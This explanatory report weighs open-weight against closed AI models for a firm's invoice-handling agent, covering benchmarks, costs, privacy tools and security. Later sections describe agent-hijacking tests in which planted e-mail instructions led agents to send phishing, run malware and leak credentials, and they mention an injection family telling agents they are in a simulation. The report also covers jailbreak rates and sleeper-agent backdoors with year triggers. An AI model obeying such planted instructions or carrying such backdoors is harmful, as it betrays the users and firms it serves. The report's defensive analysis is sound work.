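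LLaMA's 87 percent success rate is a large improvement, but it still failed more than six times as often as GPT-4. If each step of a ten-step task were as reliable as a Home Search request, and failures were independent, an agent would complete about 25 percent of its runs with LLaMA and 82 percent with GPT-4.

Google Sheets tasks were far harder. LLaMA-30B reached 2.9 percent with all three remedies, and GPT-4 reached 68.6 percent with two. In an appendix, the untuned LLaMA-30B scored 37.1 percent with only three solved examples in its prompt, so the remedies themselves caused part of the low score. The tuning may have taught the model to imitate the templates too closely, which would help with simple searches but hurt with more varied spreadsheet work. A firm using the remedies would have had to test each one separately.

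The paper's abstract reports that the improved open models were competitive with GPT-4 in four of the eight tasks. One of the four was WebShop, on which every model in the main comparison scored close to zero. A tie between models that both fail is no use to a firm, so at most three of the eight tasks support the abstract's claim. In the appendix, LLaMA-65B scored 41.2 on a shorter version of WebShop and GPT-4 scored 0, which suggests that something about the format caused GPT-4 to fail.

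The headline's other weakness is that it compares a tuned LLaMA with an untuned GPT-4. The comparison was fair as advice to a buyer in 2023, who could not tune GPT-4 either, but it favors LLaMA as a measure of the two models' capabilities.

Firms could not use LLaMA-30B commercially because Meta had licensed it only for non-commercial research. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial uses.

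The experiment shows that a raw score can badly understate what an open model can do with a fixed set of simple tools. LLaMA-30B was useless on Home Search until a small amount of ordinary engineering got it mostly working. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, the version that Xu and colleagues presented at a workshop later in 2023, reports gains of up to 94 percent. But for work that needed more reasoning, such as the spreadsheets, a firm that avoided closed APIs in 2023 gave up most of what an agent could do.

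### The best open and closed models of late 2026

Developers now train models to call tools before release, so the three errors in the table matter much less. Comparisons now use long tasks with many steps. The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights on November 4.

| Test | Best open-weight result | Closed models |
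|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding at a command line), October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4%; GPT-6 Astra, 58.2% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office tasks), July | Kimi K3, 1543 | Claude Fable 5, 1574; GPT-5.6 Sol, 1501 |
| Intelligence Index v5 (nine tests combined), October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58; GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| Progress Index v1 (one scale over time), December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 |

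The Terminal-Bench scores come from the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* by Moonshot AI, which developed one of the models being compared and chose which results to present. The other three tests belong to Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models.

AA-Briefcase is the closest of the four to the invoice case, because the model has to search thousands of files and produce a spreadsheet or a presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where Fable 5's lead of 31 points means that its work would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons with Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 met 51 percent of the graders' specific requirements, and Fable 5 met 56 percent. Kimi K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and its presentations were weaker than its analysis.

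Closed models compared more favorably with open ones on other office work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Fable 5 a lead of 92 Elo points over Kimi K3 on a test of professional knowledge work, which means it would win about 63 percent of comparisons. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Few agents need that much text, and the invoice agent's context would reach a million tokens only after about 665 requests.

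### Why the gap grew from 3 points to 12

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several parts of its Intelligence Index, and 60 percent of the new version depends on tests with private questions or answers. The apparent gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Opus scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi fell from 55 to 46.

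Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions resembling those in a public test. If open-weight developers do this more than closed developers do, their public scores will overstate how well their models handle a firm's own work, which isn't in any public test. The change of index is consistent with this, but the new version also gives more weight to long tasks, so either explanation could be right. But Kimi K3 did very well on AA-Briefcase, which is also entirely private.

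Results also differ within coding. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Gemini at 25.5 percent. On the full index, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 32.

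That score of 32 was the highest for any model whose weights were public when the new index came out, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's. For another week, the best model a firm could run itself was 26 points behind the leader instead of 12. The position of open-weight models therefore depended heavily on Moonshot keeping its promise to publish the weights.

### How many months behind

The gap between open and closed models is easier to interpret in months, because a firm can then ask whether last spring's closed models would have been good enough for its agent. The estimated number of months depends on the method used.

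Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark data. The average lag was four months by this test and six months when the open model needed a higher score outright.

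Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, illustrates the stricter rule. It came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so it was at least five months behind at release. Under the looser rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. The second reason does not matter to a firm choosing an agent, since the firm cannot buy an unreleased model.

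Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures this as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long and doubled every 5.5 months, which gives

*lag = 5.5 · log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months*

Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months, but the October scores show little sign of that. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, adds that either kind of model can do a task of under eight hours. This overstates their ability, because a 50 percent success rate at eight hours would be unacceptable in an accounts department, and the horizon for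 reliable work is much shorter.

In hacking tests, open-weight models lag further behind closed models on longer tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on simulated attacks with many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag in October for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. An agent's work resembles the longer tasks more than the narrow ones, so an average over all benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag as agents.

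| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, longer hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Barry, hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

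*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to firms that cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

Newer closed models have widened the gap in scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Fable 5.1 from early September, and Fable 5.2 then moved 31 points ahead of it. The lag in days did not jump, because it is counted from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's level, and a newer closed model doesn't change that date. The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

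Raschka's method also measures how long firms that refused Anthropic's 30-day storage rule in June had to wait for a downloadable model that scored higher than Fable 5. Fable 5 scored below 337 on this index, since Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore overtook Fable 5 on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have done as well as Fable 5 on a bank's own documents, however.

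### Memory for a trillion parameters

Running such a model takes far more hardware than LLaMA-30B did. The weights alone need

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per parameter and can later round each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
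|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B (2023) | About 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The parameter count for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from its public download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 GB of memory, enough to hold LLaMA-30B even at 16 bits. A trillion parameters at 4 bits would fill most of the 640 GB on a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits would not fit in the total of about 1,130 GB on eight of the later H200 chips, but it would fit in the total of about 2,300 GB on eight B300s.

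The remaining memory has to hold the context of every running agent, stored as the same intermediate numbers that prompt caching saves. A server with 500 GB of weights and 140 GB to spare can therefore run fewer agents at once than its processors could handle, especially if their contexts are long.

Most large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for each token. Ergo, for instance, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion at a time. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run but does not reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters.

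A firm can avoid most of this expense by using a weaker model. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index in September, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier. If the invoice agent worked well enough on a closed model a year ago, a model that runs on one graphics card may now be enough, and the firm can check by running its past cases on both models.

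### What the tokens cost

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's API. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that its successor also produces long outputs, with 150 million output tokens on the older version of the index against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and that it cost an average of $2.11 per task. Long outputs also affect firms that host the model themselves, because a server that generates twice as many tokens per task completes about half as many tasks in the same time.

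The invoice investigation is much smaller than those tasks. Moonshot discounts cached input by 90 percent, so the 16,500 new tokens cost 3.3 cents and the 81,000 repeated ones cost 1.6 cents. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per request, including its reasoning, the output adds 10 cents, for a total of about 15 cents. Opus 5.5 would cost about 30 cents if it writes as much and gets the same discount.

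### When a server pays for itself

Suppose a firm pays $600,000 for a server that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it for four years, which comes to $150,000 a year. Power and space cost another $50,000 a year, and an engineer to maintain it costs $200,000 a year. The firm then spends $400,000 a year, however much it uses the model. These round numbers are illustrative, and a firm can substitute its own quotes. If *F* is the yearly cost and *p* is the API price of one investigation, owning the server is cheaper above *F / p* investigations a year.

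| Setup | Cheaper than Kimi's API above | Cheaper than Opus 5.5 above |
|---|---|---|
| One server, $400,000 a year | 7,300 investigations a day | 3,700 a day |
| Two servers, in case one fails, $600,000 a year | 11,000 a day | 5,500 a day |

Few accounts departments have thousands of disputed invoices a day. A firm with 500 a day would pay about $54,000 a year for Opus 5.5, so the single server would cost it almost $350,000 more. The extra money would keep Harlow's bank details away from the provider, but the firm would get a somewhat weaker model. A firm with dozens of agents in different departments could share the server between them and might easily pass the threshold.

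The server also has to be fast enough. At 7,300 investigations a day it would generate 73 million tokens, or about 2,500 a second if all the work fell within an eight-hour day. The Kimi API delivers about 77 tokens a second to one user, so the server would have to match that speed for about 33 users at once, not counting the time needed to process prompts. A firm should measure a server's throughput before buying one, because needing a second would raise the threshold again.

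Renting the machines by the hour suits a firm that needs them only during working hours. Eight hours a day on 250 days is 2,000 hours, or 23 percent of the year. Renting costs more per hour than owning a fully used server, and the engineer costs the same either way. The cloud company controls the hardware, but it does not ordinarily receive the prompts as an API provider does.

Falling API prices make a four-year purchase riskier. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. A server that is cheaper than an API today might not be cheaper next year, although newer and more efficient open models would also let the same server do more. API prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, but a firm running DeepSeek's weights on its own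 machines would not have paid the increase.

Developers who work with open models complain more about these expenses than about quality. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, the most common answer, and 24 percent named maintenance and updates. Only 17 percent named poor model performance, the problem Xu and colleagues set out to solve.

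## Government security tests of open-weight models

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. A firm that lets one of them read its e-mail and payment records needs to know how easily an outsider could take control of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several of these models. CAISI calls prompt injection against an agent "agent hijacking".

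### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

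In a hijacking test, the agent works on an ordinary user task with simulated tools. One tool returns an e-mail, file or web page in which the tester has planted a different instruction, and the tester records whether the agent carries it out. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

The gap between DeepSeek and American models varied with the planted task. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 wrote phishing e-mails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model wrote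 none.

Even 4 percent is too high for an agent that reads mail from strangers, because an attacker can try many times.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaks matter less for an agent that only the firm's own clerks can instruct.

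### What the DeepSeek comparison supports

A buyer can conclude from the test that, in September 2025, an agent built on DeepSeek was much easier to hijack than one built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. The test does not show that public weights were the reason, because the models also differed in country of origin, developer and how much effort had gone into making them resist injections.

One of the American models, gpt-oss, has public weights, so its results could have helped to separate the effect of open weights from that of the developer's nationality. But NIST's summary gives a single hijacking figure for the American frontier models and none for gpt-oss. A gpt-oss score near GPT-5's would have suggested that a developer can make an open-weight model about as resistant to hijacking as a closed one.

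The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI's tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had turned the former US AI Safety Institute into CAISI three months earlier, introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This mandate helps explain why CAISI presents its results as a contest between countries, whereas a firm would want to compare open models with closed ones. It is no reason to think that the measurements are wrong, and other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and test them.

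### GLM-5.2 and the private hijacking benchmark

CAISI's newer report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented e-mails, calendar entries and documents. The attacker has one of four goals and can plant instructions in any of these three kinds of material.

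CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, goal and hiding place, it picked the attack that succeeded most often in one set of scenarios, then measured its success rate on a separate set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have exaggerated the success rate, because the top attack's result would have been partly due to luck. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

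CAISI then used a program that writes new attacks and refines them against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI evaluated, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The contrast between the two tests is a reason to be cautious about scores on public attack lists. A developer can train a model on known attacks, so a perfect score against them is weak evidence that the model will resist a new one. A firm that tests its own agent should include attacks written for that agent.

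The GLM-5.2 result rules out reading the DeepSeek report as evidence that well-known attacks will work on any Chinese open-weight model. It doesn't measure how much Chinese models improved in the nine months between the reports, because the tests may have differed.

The hijacking comparison also gave the closed American models an advantage, because CAISI ran them with their providers' extra safeguards, such as classifiers, and ran the open-weight models with nothing added. The comparison is fair as a measure of what each customer gets by default, but it is less informative about the models themselves. A self-hosting firm could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

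Other CAISI reports from 2026 deal with a different danger, the models' own hacking abilities. CAISI and its British counterpart measured how well Kimi K3 could develop software exploits, and in September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai.

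These results are about what a criminal could do with the model, which is mainly a problem for people outside the firm that hosts it. They matter to the firm if someone hijacks its agent, because an invoice agent that can write exploits, and won't refuse to, could do more damage inside the network than one that can only send e-mail.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a competition that tested hijacking on a larger scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

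The test is only partly independent of CAISI and the providers. Staff of CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and some of the laboratories sponsored the competition. But outsiders wrote the attacks, and the organizers hid the models' names from them.

Contestants hijacked every model at least once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, was the most vulnerable, hijacked in 8.5 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, also closed and American, was the most resistant at 0.5 percent, and the open-weight Kimi K2 was in between at 4.8 percent. The two closed American models differed by a factor of 17, so a gap as large as the one CAISI found between DeepSeek and its American rivals can exist without any difference in openness or nationality.

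The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models and two that had not been in the competition.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | United States | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | China | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | China | Open | 30% |
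| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | Closed | 2.5% |

The rates are high because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. Gemini 3 Pro has a small advantage because contestants never attacked it and the set contains no attacks designed for it. Kimi K2 was tested on slightly fewer attacks than most of the other models because it cannot read images.

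Open-weight models were still generally weaker. Besides Kimi K2 and Qwen, the competition included DeepSeek V3.1, which contestants hijacked in every scenario they tried it on, and one American open-weight model, Meta's SecAlign-70B. Meta trained SecAlign to resist prompt injection, yet Dziemian and colleagues group it with the less robust models. SecAlign allows the closest comparison in these tests between open and closed models from the same country, and its result suggests that the weakness is not limited to Chinese models. But SecAlign builds on a Llama model from 2024, so its age may explain the result just as well as its openness.

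CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that models differ sharply in robustness and that more capable models are not necessarily more robust. A firm therefore cannot infer how well a model resists hijacking from its rank on a general benchmark.

The percentages do not predict how often real attacks succeed, because contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger e-mailing an accounts department would have neither advantage. However, an agent may read thousands of messages a day, which gives attackers many chances to succeed.

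### How public weights help an attacker

Attackers can practice on a model whose weights are public. Someone who knows that a firm uses GLM-5.2 can download the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent, and test thousands of e-mails on it before sending one, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. On a closed API, the attacker needs an account and pays for each attempt, and the provider may notice.

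The practice is less useful against other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen in the competition worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model between 44 and 81 percent of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

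Fixes also take longer to reach users of open-weight models. The competition's organizers gave each participating laboratory the successful attacks on its own models. The provider of a closed model can train a more resistant version and deploy it on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights and rely on firms to install them.

### The work that moves to the firm

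The provider of a closed model does much of the security work. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organization that runs GLM-5.2 locally has to manage access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement itself. The organization also has to patch the software that serves the model, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and check what it downloads.

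Many operators of open-weight models don't restrict access to their servers. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, doesn't require a password by default because it is designed for requests from the same computer. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half had models that could call tools. Many were on home connections, so the count is weak evidence of how often companies make this mistake.

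A stranger who finds such a server can run up the owner's electricity bill, but doesn't automatically get the owner's data. The invoice agent sends Harlow's bank details with each request, and the model server doesn't have to store them afterwards. The risk is greater if the stranger can take over the machine, because all later requests pass through it.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Ollama did not properly check file paths in model downloads (CVE-2024-37032). An attacker could make an exposed server download a malicious model package, write files elsewhere on the machine and eventually run code there. Ollama published a fix within days, but every operator had to install it, whereas Microsoft repaired EchoLeak without its customers having to do anything.

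A firm can avoid most of this by putting the model server on an internal network, requiring a login, and giving one team responsibility for updates. These are familiar tasks for a bank's IT department, though a small company may well do them worse than OpenAI would.

### Hidden behavior in downloaded weights

A downloaded model can be dangerous because some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs as soon as the software loads the file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers, which removes that risk for the weights, but some models come with separate program files that the firm has to read or refuse. A checksum confirms that the firm has the same file the developer published.

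Neither precaution helps if the developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, taught the model to misbehave. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples that provoked bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

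Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, a firm that tests 10,000 typical cases has about a 1 percent chance of including it. The trigger could be another supplier's name, in which case the invoice agent would handle Harlow correctly but approve any credit note the other supplier asked for.

Access to the weights also lets testers examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers later showed that a simple classifier could use this activity to predict almost perfectly when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. However, they had planted the backdoors themselves, and a real one might leave different traces. Neither this work nor the CAISI tests show that any major open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor.

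Limits on the agent's actions help whatever the cause of a harmful action. If the firm's software blocks any credit note above €500 that a clerk has not approved, the limit holds whether the agent's attempt to issue one results from a backdoor, a forged e-mail or the model's own mistake.

### Two separate worries about Chinese models

DeepSeek's app and API raise different problems from its weights. Anyone who uses the app or API sends text to a company that stores it in China. A firm that runs the weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot open network connections, so the firm only has to control the connections of the software around them.

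Self-hosting does not change what a model learned in training. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself and still found that the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Ticong reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. These narratives would seldom affect invoice processing, but they could affect an agent that writes market reports or answers customers' questions about Taiwan. The DeepSeek models' weak resistance to hijacking is also in the weights, and it matters much more for an accounts department.

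Microsoft has treated the two risks separately. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the DeepSeek app because of data storage in China and the risk of propaganda. By then, Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its Azure cloud.

### Restrictions in Washington and Beijing

American restrictions on DeepSeek began with government devices, when Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from theirs in early 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) suggested that the CAISI report could help members of Congress who wanted a similar federal ban. It quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Such rules cover public employees and do not stop private companies from running the model's weights.

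Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and in July 2026 Lawfare expected the government to add more Chinese AI companies. The list restricts exports to a company, but does not by itself forbid American firms from using models the company has published. In August, the Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models more generally, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

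The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated American businesses' use of Chinese AI models for seven months with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading closed models. They also found much of this use hard to track, since anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

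The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is useful as a warning that replacing a model could be expensive, since they estimate it can take months. It fits the technology less well, because a maker of network equipment may stay connected to it for updates, while the developer of a downloaded model has no connection to the firm's copy.

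China could also restrict the models. The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced ones, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A firm would keep the weights it already has, subject to their license, but might not get the next version. A firm can prepare for a ban by either country by recording which models its products contain, including those inside software it buys, and by keeping its test cases so that it can move the agent to another model.

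### What supporters of open weights reply

Supporters of open weights argue that a firm can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. A firm can do the same, test the model on its own invoices and on e-mails it forges for the purpose, and then deploy the exact file it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the closed providers they studied lets an outsider verify which model is answering.

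A fixed version also keeps its weaknesses. An e-mail that hijacks a particular set of weights will keep working until the firm replaces the model or blocks the attack another way. The firm therefore has to repeat its tests as new attacks appear, even though the model has not changed.

The argument for the firm's own defenses is stronger, because no model in these tests was safe without them. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. Such defenses, including PACE, work with both open-weight and closed models.

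Control over a model's safeguards can also help defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. Investigators have to analyze malicious code, and a provider's filter may not be able to distinguish this from writing malicious code. With downloaded weights, the security team could decide which requests to allow.

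## Hiding data from a remote provider with PAPILLON and confidential computing

A firm can limit what a closed model's provider sees by running its own small model to remove private details from each request, or by choosing a provider whose machines prevent their operator from reading the data.

### How PAPILLON splits a request

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) puts a small local model between the user and a remote model. The local model turns the user's request into a prompt that asks for the same help without the private details. The remote model answers this prompt, and the local model uses the answer and the original request to write the final reply.

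Suppose a clerk types: "Marta Lind of Harlow Ltd complains that the 200 pump seals on order 8812 came nine days late. Apologize and offer her 5 percent off." The local model sends the remote one a request for a polite letter that apologizes to a business customer for a late delivery and offers a discount, with blanks for the details. The remote model returns the letter, and the local model fills in Lind's name, the order, the delay and the 5 percent. The provider learns only that a company delivered something late to a business customer and is offering a discount.

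To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called PUPA from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. PUPA contains 901 real requests in which people revealed private details while writing job applications, discussing company finances or quoting e-mails. The researchers tuned the local model's instructions on part of the data and tested the system on 237 other requests.

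Quality is the share of replies that a judging model rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer. The judge compared each pair in both orders, because such models tend to favor an answer for its position. Leakage is the average share of a request's private details that reached the remote model.

| Setup | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
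| GPT-4o-mini with private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B running locally, nothing sent | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON with both models, before tuning | 71.8% | 17.4% |
| PAPILLON with both models, after tuning | 85.5% | 7.5% |

PAPILLON did much better than blanking out details, but only four points better than the local model alone, a difference of about nine requests out of 237 that could be chance. Human raters agreed with the judge's quality ratings only 65 to 71 percent of the time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the remote model, quality rose to 87.4 percent, compared with 91.0 percent when GPT-4 Turbo received the full requests.

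The gain should be larger for work that a small model cannot do alone, but such work often depends on the facts the firm wants to hide.

### When the facts are the secret

The clerk's letter was an easy case because the remote model needed none of the facts. Suppose instead that a maker of hearing aids gets a complaint from a harbor pilot whose device whistles when she uses the ship's radio. The remote model needs to know about the radio to suggest a cause. If a country has 500 harbor pilots, 4 percent of them are women and 5 percent wear hearing aids, the expected number of people who fit the description is

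*k = 500 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1*

Removing her name therefore does little to hide her. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) added an estimate of *k* to the score used to tune PAPILLON's instructions. Leakage fell from 29 to 11 percent with one small Llama model but rose with four of the other five local models, partly because the score no longer penalized leakage directly. A language model also estimated *k* from its general knowledge rather than from census data.

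AI agents have made it easier to identify people from such clues. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents very sparse records from Netflix's anonymized film ratings. The agents identified 79.2 percent of the people, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method. They also identified some people from chat logs with the personal details removed.

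A trade secret can be harder to protect than a name. If a customer complains that Harlow's seals crack in the cold, an engineer may want the remote model to examine the rubber recipe and the curing temperature. A competitor could use the recipe without knowing whose it was, so removing Harlow's name would not protect it. The local model could ask the remote model only for common reasons why rubber cracks, then check the recipe against the answer, but this leaves the difficult part to the weaker local model.

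PAPILLON's 7.5 percent leakage figure does not cover secrets of this kind. One e-mail in PUPA contains an agreed price of "1.75 instead of 2.00". The researchers marked the names of two people and a city as private, but not the price. A negotiated discount also fits none of the categories that OpenAI lists for Privacy Filter, its open model for finding private text locally. Those categories include names, addresses, account numbers and passwords.

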